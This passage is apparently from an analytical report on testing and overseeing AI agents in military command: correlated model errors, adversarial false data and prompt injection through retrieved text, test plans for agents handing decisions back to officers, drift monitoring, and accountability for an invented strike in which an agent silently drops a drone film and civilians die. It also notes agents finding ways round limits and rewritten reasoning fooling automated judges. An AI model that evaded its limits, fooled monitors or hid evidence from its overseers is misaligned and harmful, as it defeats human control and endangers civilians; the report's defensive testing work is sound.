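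Human staffs would produce different plans too. The problem arises when each division treats its plan as the system's answer and assumes that its neighbour has the same one. Some runs can also take longer than others, so one division may start preparing the bridge for demolition before the other has a plan to compare.

The headquarters above them could use the variation by running the problem ten times. If nine plans kept the bridge, the choice would be fairly stable. If only five did, the choice would be unsettled, and a commander should look at the reasons on each side. This takes about ten times the computing, and even if nine plans agreed, they would all come from the same model. A single run is also a poor basis for judging a planning system. Richard and colleagues cite a 2026 study of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, in which seven had reported effects smaller than the ordinary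 variation between runs.

### What agreement between agents is worth

Five agents separately assess why the enemy's trucks left the village, and all conclude that the enemy is withdrawing. Their agreement would be strong evidence if their mistakes were independent, but little better than one agent's opinion if they were copies of one model reading the same reports.

For *n* equally reliable assessments, the effective number of independent ones is

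*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*),

where *r* is the correlation between the errors of any two of them. When *r* is 0, five assessments count as five, and when *r* is 1 they count as one. Five agents with *r* = 0.8 amount to 5/4.2, or about 1.2. Adding agents hardly helps, because the effective number can't exceed 1/*r*, which in this case is 1.25.

The formula comes from survey sampling. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea behind it, the "design effect", to a 1965 book by the statistician Leslie Kish. A pollster learns less about a country by interviewing 100 people in one village than by interviewing 100 people across the country, because neighbours tend to be alike.

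*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives the formula for repeated answers from an AI model. If each answer is right with probability *s*, its variance is *s*(1 − *s*). The variance of the number of right answers is *n* of these terms, plus a covariance of *r* × *s*(1 − *s*) for each of the *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the share of answers that are right:

*s*(1 − *s*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*.

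A group of *m* independent answers would have a variance of *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*. Setting the two variances equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number.

The derivation assumes that every assessment is equally likely to be right and that every pair has the same correlation. A real group might consist of four copies of one model and an experienced intelligence officer, and the formula would understate the officer's contribution. The formula also describes how much an average varies, not the chance that a unanimous answer is right.

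An invented example illustrates this chance. Five agents are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, a unanimous answer is right 99.9% of the time. Suppose instead that all five repeat the same source on 80% of questions (*r* = 0.8) and judge independently on the rest. If that source is also right 80% of the time, a unanimous answer is right only about 82% of the time. A commander who treated five matching assessments as nearly certain would be wrong on almost one in five of them.

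An average correlation can also understate how often all the models are wrong together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) examined 15 leading models whose errors had an average correlation of 0.46 on one set of 480 questions. A standard statistical model based on that figure predicted that all 15 would be wrong together on about 0.1% of the questions, but they were all wrong on 16, or 3.3%.

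Agents that start out independent can lose that independence as they work. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes two causes of false consensus. The first is a shared base model, shared training or shared prompts. The second is conformity, where agents that see one another's answers move towards the apparent majority, which makes the majority look stronger to the next agent.

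### How often different models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models in all. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

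A vote can't correct mistakes that most of the voters share. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions and found that when models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but counting votes didn't reveal which one.

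Other researchers have measured error correlations, which, unlike those percentages, correspond to *r* in the formula. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three models to forecast events. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two responses was better. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared models on 62 tasks.

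| Study | Models | Average *r* | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiro | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.77 | 1.2 of 3 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 of 3 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Five small open models, each prompted in two ways | 0.18 | 3.8 of 10 |
| *Response drift across frontier large language models* | Claude and Gemini | 0.12 | 1.8 of 2 |
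| *Response drift across frontier large language models* | A group of weaker models | 0.90 | At most 1.1 |

(Hossain and colleagues calculated their own effective numbers. The others come from putting the reported correlations into the formula.)

The results vary too widely for a headquarters to rely on any one of them. Spiro's figure probably overstates how much judgement the models share. He defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 0 or 1, so two models that answered "about 50%" to everything would have highly correlated errors even if they shared no particular misconception. The near-zero correlation between Claude and Gemini shows that two good models can differ usefully, at least on some tasks. But Hossain and colleagues found that models from different companies shared their errors about as much as three models from one company did (0.42 against 0.40), so using different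 suppliers is little guarantee that the models will make different errors.

Additional copies of the same model probably add the least information. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.9 between the errors in repeated answers from one small model, on three of four sets of questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. At that correlation, five answers give about as much information as 1.1 independent ones.

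None of these studies asked models to assess an enemy. A headquarters would have to record its agents' separate answers in exercises, see which turned out wrong, and calculate *r* for the questions that matter to it.

### Monoculture in command

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat fear a loss of variety, which they call algorithmic monoculture, and it could affect a whole force as well as one staff. Shared errors in a single headquarters may lead to one bad decision. But if every headquarters in a theatre relies on similar models, all of them may miss the same warning, and the headquarters above them won't receive a dissenting report that might have made it look again.

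In a hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, up to 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants, then interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had chosen at random. Headquarters that rely on agents could likewise all overlook the same odd report that somebody ought to investigate. The simulation gives some idea of the scale of this danger, but the comparison with random choice exaggerates it, since 20 excellent recruiters would also rightly agree in rejecting some applicants.

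Standardisation also has advantages. Officers who move between headquarters already know the software, technicians have fewer systems to secure, and everyone uses the same definitions. The argument against monoculture is therefore weak for tasks such as adding up fuel, where agreement is the aim and anyone can check the total, but much stronger for judging what an enemy intends.

### False data from an adversary

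An adversary can exploit shared errors by putting false data into sources that agents read, such as public websites, commercial traffic data or a compromised sensor feed. If five agents repeat the same false item from a shared source, the staff can mistake their reports for five separate confirmations. Luzeaux warns that the feeds themselves may also seem to confirm one another while all relying on the same satellites or data supplier.

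He also warns that a clean, coherent feed can be more dangerous than an obviously degraded one, because officers distrust position reports that are full of gaps but have no such reason to distrust smooth, false ones. He would have software watch for signs such as sudden changes in how often a source reports and unusual patterns of agreement between sources. Text is a further problem because a language model may treat a sentence in a retrieved document as an instruction. Richard and colleagues point out that checking the format of incoming data therefore doesn't show that it is safe for an agent to read.

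When headquarters share models and sources, a deception that fools one may fool them all, and an opponent may be able to practise it beforehand if one of the models is on public sale. Armies have long used decoys and false radio traffic against human staffs, but when headquarters differ, the opponent has to deceive each of them, and some officer may have seen the trick before.

### Agreement within a coalition

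Suppose three allied nations each run their own agents, and a coalition orchestrator combines the results. Nation A's radar detects artillery moving towards a border town. A shares the report with Nation B, which has no sensor there, and B's agent passes it on as "intelligence indicates artillery movement". Nation C also reports the movement but can't release its source. The coalition display shows that three nations agree.

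They agree, but there may be only one observation. A knows what its radar saw, B may not realise that A has reported the same thing, and nobody outside C can tell whether C's source is independent. In the formula's terms, the effective number could be anything from one to two, and the coalition cannot determine it. Richard and colleagues conclude that such a common layer makes the partners' views more consistent but the quality of the information harder to verify. National authorities also find it harder to oversee a system that nobody clearly owns.

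Classification rules exist for good reasons, so asking everyone to reveal their sources won't work. Nations could perhaps attach a coded tag to each report, so that software could detect when two reports come from the same observation without showing what it was. Matching tags would still reveal who shares intelligence with whom. Without such tags, displaying "one known source, two not checkable" would be more honest than displaying "three nations agree".

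### Human staffs do this too

Human staffs have always passed on rumours as facts, drawn up supply plans for the wrong day and agreed with confident colonels. It is therefore fair to compare agents with a human headquarters, and agents might do better.

There is some evidence that people's errors are more varied than the models'. Spiro cites earlier work that found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, compared with 0.77 between the models. Those forecasters answered different questions, however, so the gap is uncertain. On Spiro's own questions, the human community's combined forecast had a Brier score of 0.084, against 0.161 for the best model (lower is better). But that community consists of skilled volunteers with plenty of time, unlike a military staff working at 0300.

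Spiro also reports that human forecasts made before ChatGPT showed much the same pattern of bias across subjects as the models' forecasts do. The comparison covers only five subject categories and isn't statistically significant, but a similarity would make sense because models learn from human writing. If the similarity is real, an officer checking an agent's output may overlook some of the same things the agent did.

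A human staff still has two advantages. An officer can usually say who told him something, and different headquarters have different people in them. The advantage of agents is that software can record every message between them, while informal conversations between officers go unrecorded. A headquarters that used those records could trace a mistaken report faster than a human staff can. The reply that humans make the same mistakes is a good argument against rejecting agents outright, but not against keeping the records.

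### Remedies and their costs

The most useful remedy is probably to mark every entry with its original source, its time, and whether somebody observed it or an agent inferred it. The commander would then see that both confirmations of the damaged bridge came from the same patrol.

Xie and colleagues tested a stricter version, in which software between the agents splits each message into separate claims. The software passes on claims that follow from a confirmed record, sends back those that contradict it, and either labels or checks the rest. This kept the planted error out of the final result in at least 89% of runs. Checking every uncertain claim takes time, so one setting checks only those from agents that combine results or make decisions. An agent also has to store each entry's source when it creates the entry, and Richard and colleagues find that few deployed systems seem to do this.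 A force that buys a system without this feature may struggle to add it later.

An officer needs time to examine each disagreement between agents that the system shows her. If agents differed on 30 entries and each took two minutes to examine, she would spend an hour on them. It would be better to show only the disagreements where a different answer would change an order. The system should also record each agent's answer before that agent sees the others', since agents may otherwise conform to one another before anyone can see that they disagreed.

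An independent estimate requires staff. Before a major decision, two officers could work from the original reports, without access to the agents' picture, to answer three or four questions, such as whether the bridge is usable, whether the enemy is really withdrawing and where his reserve is. They would be slower than the agents and sometimes wrong. Because the agents were supposed to make the staff smaller, a commander under pressure will also be tempted to give these officers other work. If they put the reports into the same model the agents use to save time, their estimate is no longer independent.

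Using different models can reduce accuracy. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, the effective number of judges doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. But on one set of questions the mixed group's majority was right 91.5% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on their own reached 93.3%. On a second set, about safety, the mixed group did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%. The errors of the ten judges built only from small models were far more independent than those of the three leading models, but the group was right only 60% of the time on the first set, with ties counted as wrong. Independence helps only when the assessments are good enough to be worth combining. Each extra model also needs its own testing, security approval and maintenance.

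Using different data may do more to catch mistakes than using different models. If the patrol looked at the wrong bridge, a second model given its report will probably repeat the mistake, while the same model given a new drone image might not. But sending a drone to recheck a bridge that every agent already lists as damaged leaves something else unwatched, and a staff that trusts its picture will seldom think the flight worthwhile.

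## How can a hand-off be tested before and after fielding?

Before a commander lets an agent decide something, she needs good evidence that it will keep to its limits and return the decision when it should, and that an officer will then be able to take over. Tests before fielding can provide some of this evidence. The rest has to come from watching the agent in service, because it can change after testing as it builds up memories and gains new tools.

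### One claim about a hand-off

An assurance case consists of claims about a system, the evidence for them and the argument that connects the two. For the readiness agent, which may move maintenance units in the rear, one claim might read: "When the only available maintenance unit is already supporting a combat unit, the agent returns the decision to the duty officer at least ten minutes before the unit would have to move."

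The evidence might be 300 simulated nights on which this situation arose and the agent returned the decision every time. Anyone relying on this evidence has to explain why the simulated nights are a good guide to a real one, by showing that the headquarters will run the same agent the testers ran, that the simulated reports were as late and contradictory as real ones, and that an enemy won't create situations the simulation left out.

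Richard and colleagues worry most about assurance cases that have claims and evidence but no sound argument, because such cases look complete. For example, someone who reads about 300 successes in a simulator may not notice that the simulator never delivered position reports late.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, want the steps of an assurance argument to be deductive, so that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. "The agent passed 300 tests, so it will work in service" isn't deductive, but adding the premise that service will differ from the tests in no way that matters makes it so. Somebody then has to find evidence for that premise or admit there is none. Even if nobody can prove it, the commander at least knows which doubt she is accepting.

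### What established tests take for granted

Richard and colleagues investigated whether established test methods can support such an argument for agents. They extracted 240 practices from 26 documents, mostly from Western military organisations, on testing, assuring or certifying AI-enabled and autonomous systems. They counted a practice only if the source described what testers examine, at what stage and against what criterion. They then worked out what each method assumes about the system. To help interpret the documents, they conducted a dozen interviews with people from military testing, procurement, AI evaluation and policy.

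They identify eight assumptions in four groups and argue that agents weaken all of them. For three of the groups, they also derive ten narrower claims that testers might still be able to support.

| Group | What established tests assume | Narrower claims |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can divide behaviour into classes, specify the inputs, and list the connected platforms and tools | The agent has a bounded mission; testers can recognise a bad plan behind a good-looking answer; software checks high-consequence actions against rules first |
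| Stability | Repeated trials are independent; evidence holds until somebody declares a change; the objective stays fixed | Testers can tell a change in behaviour from noise; they can trace its cause and judge whether it was warranted; corrections reach everything that depends on them in time |
| Composability | Tests of the parts are a reliable guide to the whole | Testers re-establish confidence in the assembled system; they can observe the messages between agents; they can trace failures and how errors spread; they can detect emergent capabilities or goals |
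| Supervisability | A human has the understanding, awareness, authority and time to prevent unacceptable behaviour | None, because the study didn't assess this group |

**Specifiability** concerns whether testers know in advance what to test. This is harder to know when an agent chooses its own sources. If a tester runs the same scenario in clear weather and in fog, the agent may also consult different databases in the fog, so the tester can't tell whether the fog or the databases changed its decision.

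The final answer is also a poor guide to how well the agent worked. The agent might move the right unit after relying on a report it should have rejected, or after sending the wrong unit out and calling it back. Testers therefore need to judge the trajectory, the whole sequence of queries, tool calls and delegated tasks. A second language model can read thousands of trajectories much faster than people, but Richard and colleagues cite a benchmark on which no such judge did well across all types of task. In another study, rewriting an agent's stated reasoning without changing its actions increased judges' false positives by up to 90%. Automated judges are useful for choosing which runs people should examine, but it would be unwise to certify an agent on their verdict alone.

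**Stability** is whether an agent still behaves as it did when it was tested. Testers can change only the agent's memory, so that any difference in behaviour beyond its normal variation must come from that change. They can also record all the outside responses the agent receives during a run and replay them later to reproduce a failure.

In current agent designs, information is often hard to correct once it has spread between agents and sessions. For example, if an engineer lowers a bridge's load limit from 60 tonnes to 40, the agent may keep both figures, and a subagent may still hold a summary based on 60.

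**Composability** concerns whether tests of separate parts add up to a test of the whole. In one experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, an attacker got unsafe outputs 43% of the time by combining two models, but less than 3% of the time from either model alone. The attacker chose the combination, so the figure doesn't predict what a headquarters would see. But the experiment shows that testing each agent separately isn't enough, and a change in the set of agents should prompt a new review of the case for the whole system.

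**Supervisability** is the group that matters most for a hand-back. Richard and colleagues didn't assess methods for testing it, because the evidence comes from experiments on people, which their collection of documents didn't cover. They add that judging whether an officer relies on an agent too much or too little requires first measuring how well the agent performs. Research on automation suggests that takeovers will be slow, but it doesn't provide a ready-made test for a headquarters.

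The study has other limits. It covers public documents, mainly from the United States, Britain and NATO, so classified programmes may already have solved some of these problems. The researchers found their interviewees through personal contacts. They tested no agents, so they can show by reasoning that memory can make a test out of date, but not how quickly. A commander needs to know whether her evidence will last a week or a year. The ten claims are also tentative, because many of the methods that might support them come from preprints and nobody has validated those methods for C2.

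The companies that build the underlying models also find testing difficult. In July 2026, leading AI laboratories disclosed failures in their own evaluation programmes.

### What 300 successes are worth

Suppose the agent returned the decision in all 300 simulated nights. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of 300 successes is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about 1%, since any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. For *n* trials without a failure, the bound is roughly 3/*n*.

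So the testers can't rule out a failure rate of 1%. If the situation arises three times a night, that rate would mean about one failure a month. Across twenty headquarters using the same agent, it would mean more than one every two nights. Lowering the upper bound on the failure rate to 0.1% would take 3,000 trials without a failure, and a single failure among the original 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

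These figures hold only if the trials are independent and resemble service. Agents make both conditions doubtful.

The agent's memory is one reason a hand-off is hard to test. If testers reset the agent before every trial, they learn how it behaves on its first night of use, but the headquarters will also use it on its sixtieth. If they let it remember, the trials are no longer independent, and in a series of 300, a lesson from trial 40 could influence the remaining 260.

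The agent's tools change as well. Suppose a technician connects it to a new logistics feed that lists a unit as "available" when it has no current repair job, even if it is assigned to a combat unit. The agent might fail to recognise the situation it handled correctly in 300 earlier trials. Those trials remain good evidence about the old configuration but are much weaker evidence about the new one.

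Correlation between trials can greatly reduce the evidence they provide. The testers might have run 30 scenarios ten times each to get the 300 nights. If the agent always does the same thing in a given scenario, there are only 30 independent results, and the upper bound rises to about 10%. If the correlation between runs of one scenario is 0.5, the 300 runs provide about as much evidence as 55 independent ones, and the bound is roughly 5%. Adding scenarios therefore usually helps more than repeating old ones, although repeats are needed to measure variation.

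An adversary creates a different problem, because an agent's failure rate depends partly on which situations it meets. Suppose the agent fails whenever two position reports agree and both are false. If that happens by chance on one simulated night in 500, there is a 55% chance that it never happens in a test of 300 nights. An enemy who discovers the weakness can send two matching false reports every night. Running more trials in the same simulator would do little to help, so the testers need a team that deliberately looks for weaknesses and keeps looking after the agent enters service.

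### A test plan for one hand-off

The following plan covers the readiness agent's permission to move maintenance units south of the river for twelve hours, provided that no combat unit loses its support. The agent must return the decision if the only available unit is already supporting a combat unit, if that unit's last position report is more than an hour old, or if two sources disagree about where it is.

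The testers first turn this permission into scenarios. Some should fall well within the limits. Others should test the edges, such as a unit parked on the river bank or a request that arrives one minute before the authority lapses. A few should fall outside the limits, to see whether the agent refuses or finds a way round them.

For each run, the testers judge both the result and the steps the agent took to reach it. Ordinary software can check many of these steps by looking for required events in the right order. For example, the agent must look up whom a unit supports before it orders the unit to move. This check works even though the agent words its reasoning differently each time. People then read the runs that fail and a random sample of those that pass.

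Running each scenario repeatedly shows how much the agent's results vary. Testers should report each scenario separately, because the average doesn't show where the failures occur. If an agent has a 95% success rate across 40 scenarios, each run 20 times, it might fail occasionally in every scenario, or it might fail every time in two and succeed every time in the other 38. In the second case, the commander could exclude those two situations from the agent's permission.

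Next, the testers insert faults that require a hand-back. They might delay a position report, make two databases disagree, or have a subagent return a plausible but wrong location. They should also include many ordinary cases, because an agent that handed back every decision would pass all the fault tests but be useless. In some runs, they should stop the agent from noticing the fault, so that only the officer can catch it.

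Those runs need real duty officers, preferably ones who had no part in developing the software, unlike the crews in some of the Air Force's sprints. The officers should work at the tempo they would face in battle, with other duties to attend to, and the faults should come without warning after hours of routine. The testers record whether each officer notices the fault, how long she takes to get a new order to the unit, and whether that order is right. The share of officers who finish in time is a better measure than the average time. If officers have ten minutes and take six on average, a fifth of them may still take longer than ten.

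Testers can run software thousands of times, but they may struggle to find 60 officers to take part in a hand-off test. If each of the 60 faces one fault and 57 handle it correctly in time, the observed success rate is 95%, but the true rate could be as low as 88%. Testing the same officers repeatedly would give more results, but they would soon learn to expect a fault.

The testers also cut communications at awkward moments, such as the eleventh hour of the agent's twelve-hour authority. They check that the agent stops issuing orders when its authority expires. They also check how it responds when the link returns if headquarters gave one of the units a different task during the outage.

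Finally, a staff without the agent works through the same scenarios, with as many people as the headquarters would actually have. Judges compare the results without knowing which group issued which orders. Without this comparison, nobody can tell whether a 2% error rate is a reason to hand the decision to the agent or leave it with the staff. A third group, in which officers decide with the agent's advice, would show whether handing over the decision has any benefit over advice alone.

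The testers should agree the pass marks with the commander before they start. These are invented examples.

| Measure | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Orders that break a limit and reach a unit | None in 3,000 runs across many different scenarios |
| Necessary hand-backs that the agent requests | At least 490 of 500 |
| Unnecessary hand-backs | No more than 10% of ordinary decisions |
| Variation | An acceptable move in at least 19 of 20 runs of every scenario |
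| Takeover by an officer after a fault | The right order reaches the unit in time in at least 57 of 60 cases |
| Lost communications | No order after the authority lapses, in 300 runs |
| Comparison with the human staff | No more harmful moves, and units start moving sooner |

An agent should have to meet every mark, so that a fast average can't make up for broken limits. The marks also need checking together. If the agent requests 98% of the necessary hand-backs and officers handle 95% of those correctly in time, about 7% of the dangerous cases still go wrong, minus any that officers catch without a request. A commander who finds 7% too high has to raise the marks or narrow the agent's permission.

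### What official guidance requires

The US Department of Defense, now the Department of War, has a manual for operational testing of AI that covers much of what a hand-off test should measure (DoD, 2024). Testers must evaluate how well users can predict and interpret a system's actions, including when the system leaves its expected performance range, and whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm to the mission. Every programme also needs a strategy for evaluating the human-machine team and a plan for monitoring the system.

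However, the manual as issued in December 2024 excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature. It therefore does not cover agents built on large language models, although its rules would suit them best. The exclusion fairly reflects the state of the methods and is consistent with what Richard and colleagues found, but it means the manual offers no settled standard for a programme such as Agent Network.

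The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats tests of calibrated trust, emergent behaviour and human-machine teaming as critical. The department's guidebook on testing autonomous systems during development (DoD, September 2025) acknowledges that models and measures of human-machine teams are not yet comprehensive or mature, and recommends repeated testing and continuing validation.

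*Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) works through a hypothetical programme for targeting software. According to the paper, the US defence department has extensive guidance on responsible AI, but its software acquisition pathway has no fixed step for verifying that human oversight is technically possible before a programme leaves the planning phase. A programme could therefore start building an agent before anyone has checked that an officer can stop it.

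*Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a British Ministry of Defence directive on AI in general, requires project teams to analyse how they divide functions between humans and AI at every level of autonomy, so that humans remain accountable for the system's effects and in control of them. Teams must involve users in testing, including after software updates and retraining. They must test across the intended operating conditions, including the boundaries, and demonstrate safe behaviour outside them. The directive also calls it essential to train for unusual cases that put the human-machine team under stress and make it fall back on other ways of working, so a headquarters would need to practise hand-backs.

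MOD lets a project argue that an AI system poses no greater risk than the human decisions it replaces. Comparing the system with a human-only staff could help establish this. The cover note to MOD's directive describes it as an ideal end state, since many of the supporting tools are still in development. The British directive and the American manual both largely leave performance targets to individual programmes, so neither specifies how many minutes a commander's officers should need.

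NATO seems to have contributed more principles and research than test requirements. According to NATO, its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board is responsible for turning the alliance's principles for responsible AI into standards and practices that members can share. McDermid, writing for the NATO Association of Canada, finds that the alliance still has no overarching standard for monitoring bias mitigation, which is one of those principles. In January 2026, NATO's Science and Technology Organization released a study of meaningful human control that, GovConExec reports, outlines methods for ensuring appropriate oversight. Until members agree on a common test, two allies may mean different things when they tell a coalition commander that an agent has been tested.

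### Keeping the evidence current

CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* warns that a system that tested well can fail six months into operational use because its data, surroundings and adversaries change. The decision to field an agent therefore needs regular renewal, and someone has to collect the evidence for each renewal.

Monitoring should cover what the agent does as well as the data it receives. Suppose it handed back 5% of its decisions in testing. Over its first 400 decisions in service, we would expect about 20 hand-backs. If there are only four, the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance. The nights may have been easier than the tests, or the agent may have stopped recognising situations it should hand back. An officer would have to read some trajectories to find out which.

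Richard and colleagues find that monitoring is currently more mature for data than for agents' behaviour. Some newer methods compare an agent's recent behaviour with a baseline that adjusts over time. This can detect sudden changes quickly, but it can also hide a slow decline. If the hand-back rate falls by a tenth of its value each week, software that compares each week only with the one before may never raise an alarm, although the rate will have fallen by almost three quarters after twelve weeks.

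One way to check whether a fielded agent has changed is to keep a frozen copy of the version the testers approved, with its original model, settings and memory. Technicians periodically give the copy a sample of the working agent's inputs and compare the two sets of decisions. A difference may be a fault, or it may reflect something the working agent has learned, such as a road closure, so people have to decide whether the change is an improvement. If it is, the testers can set a new baseline by repeating the important tests on the working agent with its accumulated memory.

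The evidence also needs an expiry date. For the readiness agent, the commander might accept the test results for 60 days, or until any of these events:

- The supplier changes the model, or technicians change the agent's instructions.
- The agent gains a tool, a data source or a new subagent.
- It has accumulated more memory than any agent in the tests.
- The enemy starts using a deception that the tests didn't include.

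Sixty days is an invented figure, and experience with the frozen copy would show whether it is too long. Not every change needs the full set of tests. Richard and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from medical device regulation, in which a developer gets advance approval for a limited range of modifications. With this kind of approval, for instance, a headquarters could run only a short regression test before adding another feed of a type the agent already handles.

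*A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a white paper on software-defined defence, describes the Evidential Tool Bus, a framework that produces a timestamped assurance record each time a system receives a patch. Certifying authorities can then see what changed and why. But an agent's memory can change without a patch, so the evidence still needs an expiry date.

Retesting also depends on contracts, because the model's supplier may be the only party that knows when the model has changed, and a headquarters can't retest after a change it hasn't heard about. MOD requires teams to monitor AI performance "at an appropriate rate", but CSIS finds that this duty has not yet led to concrete contract terms.

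Somebody also needs the authority to withdraw the permission. Under the British directive, an operational system that behaves outside acceptable bounds must be taken out of use until people at the appropriate level have reviewed it. Under the American manual, testers support ways to disengage a fielded system or return it to an earlier version or a safer mode. The senior officer who approved the agent may be asleep at 0300, so it makes sense to let the duty officer suspend the permission at once and to require a named senior officer to restore it. Suspending it by mistake causes some delay, while failing to suspend it could leave a combat unit without support. The headquarters must have enough people to take over the work, or the duty officer will hesitate to use her authority.

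### Testing in wartime

Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that many people think assurance is costly and slows innovation. This complaint is stronger in war, because an enemy can change methods within weeks and a system that needs a year of testing may be out of date when it arrives. Waiting also does harm if the agent would make fewer mistakes than the exhausted officers it could relieve.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that assurance should be continuous and incremental, and part of the design from the start. For a hand-off, that means testing a narrow permission first, such as permission to move maintenance units. Three thousand simulated runs of ten minutes each would take ten hours on 50 computers. If ten officers can take part in each half-day session, 60 officers need three days. A headquarters could therefore test this permission in about a week, though it would need far longer to test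 permission to "manage the division's logistics". This assumes that the simulator and scenarios already exist. Building them could take months, so armed forces should do it before a war.

Testing can also continue during operations. The agent could make decisions without any authority to carry them out, while officers go on deciding as before. At 40 decisions a night, the staff would have 300 comparisons in about eight nights, all from situations with a real enemy, which no simulator can fully match. However, comparisons from eight nights in one sector would be highly correlated. They also would not test how well an officer could take over from the agent, because the commander never handed it the decisions.

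Narrow permissions can interact, even if each was tested separately. An agent allowed to move maintenance units and reroute fuel, for example, could use both powers in a way that neither test covered, and ten permissions make 45 possible pairs. Each new permission should therefore come with a test of the agent using all its permissions together.

Sometimes there won't be time even for a week of tests. MOD accepts that projects can't yet meet all its requirements, and asks them to understand the resulting risk and plan how to comply. A commander under attack could similarly record which tests she skipped and let the agent's permission lapse after one night unless she renews it. If she skipped the trials with officers, she should limit the agent to moves that a unit can reverse, because she doesn't know whether anyone could take over in time.

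## Who answers for a decision an agent made, and what do law and policy require?

An agent can't stand trial, pay compensation or be relieved of command, so people or the state they serve must answer for its decisions. Their responsibility can be legal, military or moral, and the three kinds don't always fall on the same person.

Legal responsibility arises when somebody breaks the law. In most cases a person commits a war crime only if she acts intentionally or knowingly, although some courts accept recklessness. A state answers for its armed forces' violations, and may owe compensation, even if no individual committed a crime.

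"Command responsibility" has a narrow and a broad meaning. In international criminal law, a commander is guilty if her subordinates commit crimes, she knew or should have known about them, and she failed to prevent or punish them. Software can't commit a crime, so this rule doesn't apply to a commander whose agent makes a mistake. Within an army, the phrase means that a commander answers to her superiors for whatever her unit does. They can relieve her of command without showing that anyone broke the law.

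Moral blame depends on what a person could reasonably have known and done. A commander may lose her post over an error nobody could have foreseen, while a careless official who broke no law deserves much of the blame.

### One strike and four people

In this invented case, a division uses an agent to combine intelligence reports and propose artillery targets. The commander lets it choose its sources and rank the targets, but an officer must approve every strike. At 0200 the agent proposes a farmhouse as an enemy command post, citing radio intercepts, tyre tracks and a captured map. A drone had filmed families carrying bedding into the house at 2300. The agent left the film out because two earlier identifications from the same camera had proved wrong, and it had recorded in its memory that the camera was unreliable after dark. A major checks the three items on her screen and finds nothing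 wrong. She approves the strike at 0204, and the shells kill nine civilians.

| Person | What they could have known | What they could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| The commander who granted the authority | The agent picked its own sources and could learn to discount some | She could have required a fresh look at every building before a strike |
| The major who approved | None of the three items showed who was in the house that night | She could have asked for a current image, or refused |
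| The developer | Two errors were enough to make the agent drop a source | He could have made the agent list what it dropped |
| The official who fielded the system | Testers had cleared the agent's memory before each trial | He could have demanded tests with weeks of accumulated memory |

None of the four knew about the film. An inquiry would probably begin with the major because she acted last, but she had the least time and information. Whether she deserves blame depends partly on how many other proposals she had to review that hour, which the commander decided. If the developer had warned the official in writing about the memory and the official fielded the agent anyway, much of the blame would move to the official. A record of who granted the authority, and on what conditions, would help an inquiry decide who was to blame.

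Nobody here meant to kill civilians or knew the shells would, so a war crimes conviction is unlikely. The state may still have broken its duty to take precautions.

The US department has recently made the developer's share of responsibility more explicit. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes guidance, in force since 8 September 2026, under which developers remain fully accountable for the security, functionality and integrity of code that AI writes for them, and must record which models and versions they used. An inquiry could use those records to trace a fault in the code. But the agent in this case may have run exactly as its developer wrote it, and gone wrong because of what it learned after deployment.

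### What the law of armed conflict requires

The main rules on attacks are in the first Additional Protocol of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. The United States hasn't joined the protocol but accepts its core rules as customary law, which binds every state.

Under the rule of distinction, forces may attack only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The rule on precautions applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military.

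These duties fall on people, but the protocol doesn't require them to make every part of the assessment themselves. Commanders already rely on analysts' reports and computer estimates of blast damage. The protocol's drafters weren't thinking about software, so they didn't specify how much of the assessment it may make.

This matters for proportionality even when a human formally makes the judgement. Suppose a strike has a 90% chance of killing two civilians and a 10% chance of killing 40, because the building may be a shelter. The most likely number of deaths is two, but the average is 5.8. An agent that displays only "two" has made part of the proportionality assessment by choosing which figure to show.

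Annett and Giordano think that, at least for now, only human reasoning can assess proportionality. They accept that waiting for a human causes some delay, but argue that it allows more accurate judgment. Their claim is probably too broad, since software can estimate how many people are in a building, perhaps better than a tired officer. It is much more convincing when applied to weighing civilian harm against military advantage. The value of destroying a command post depends on what the commander is trying to achieve, and there is no agreed scale for comparing military advantage with civilian lives.

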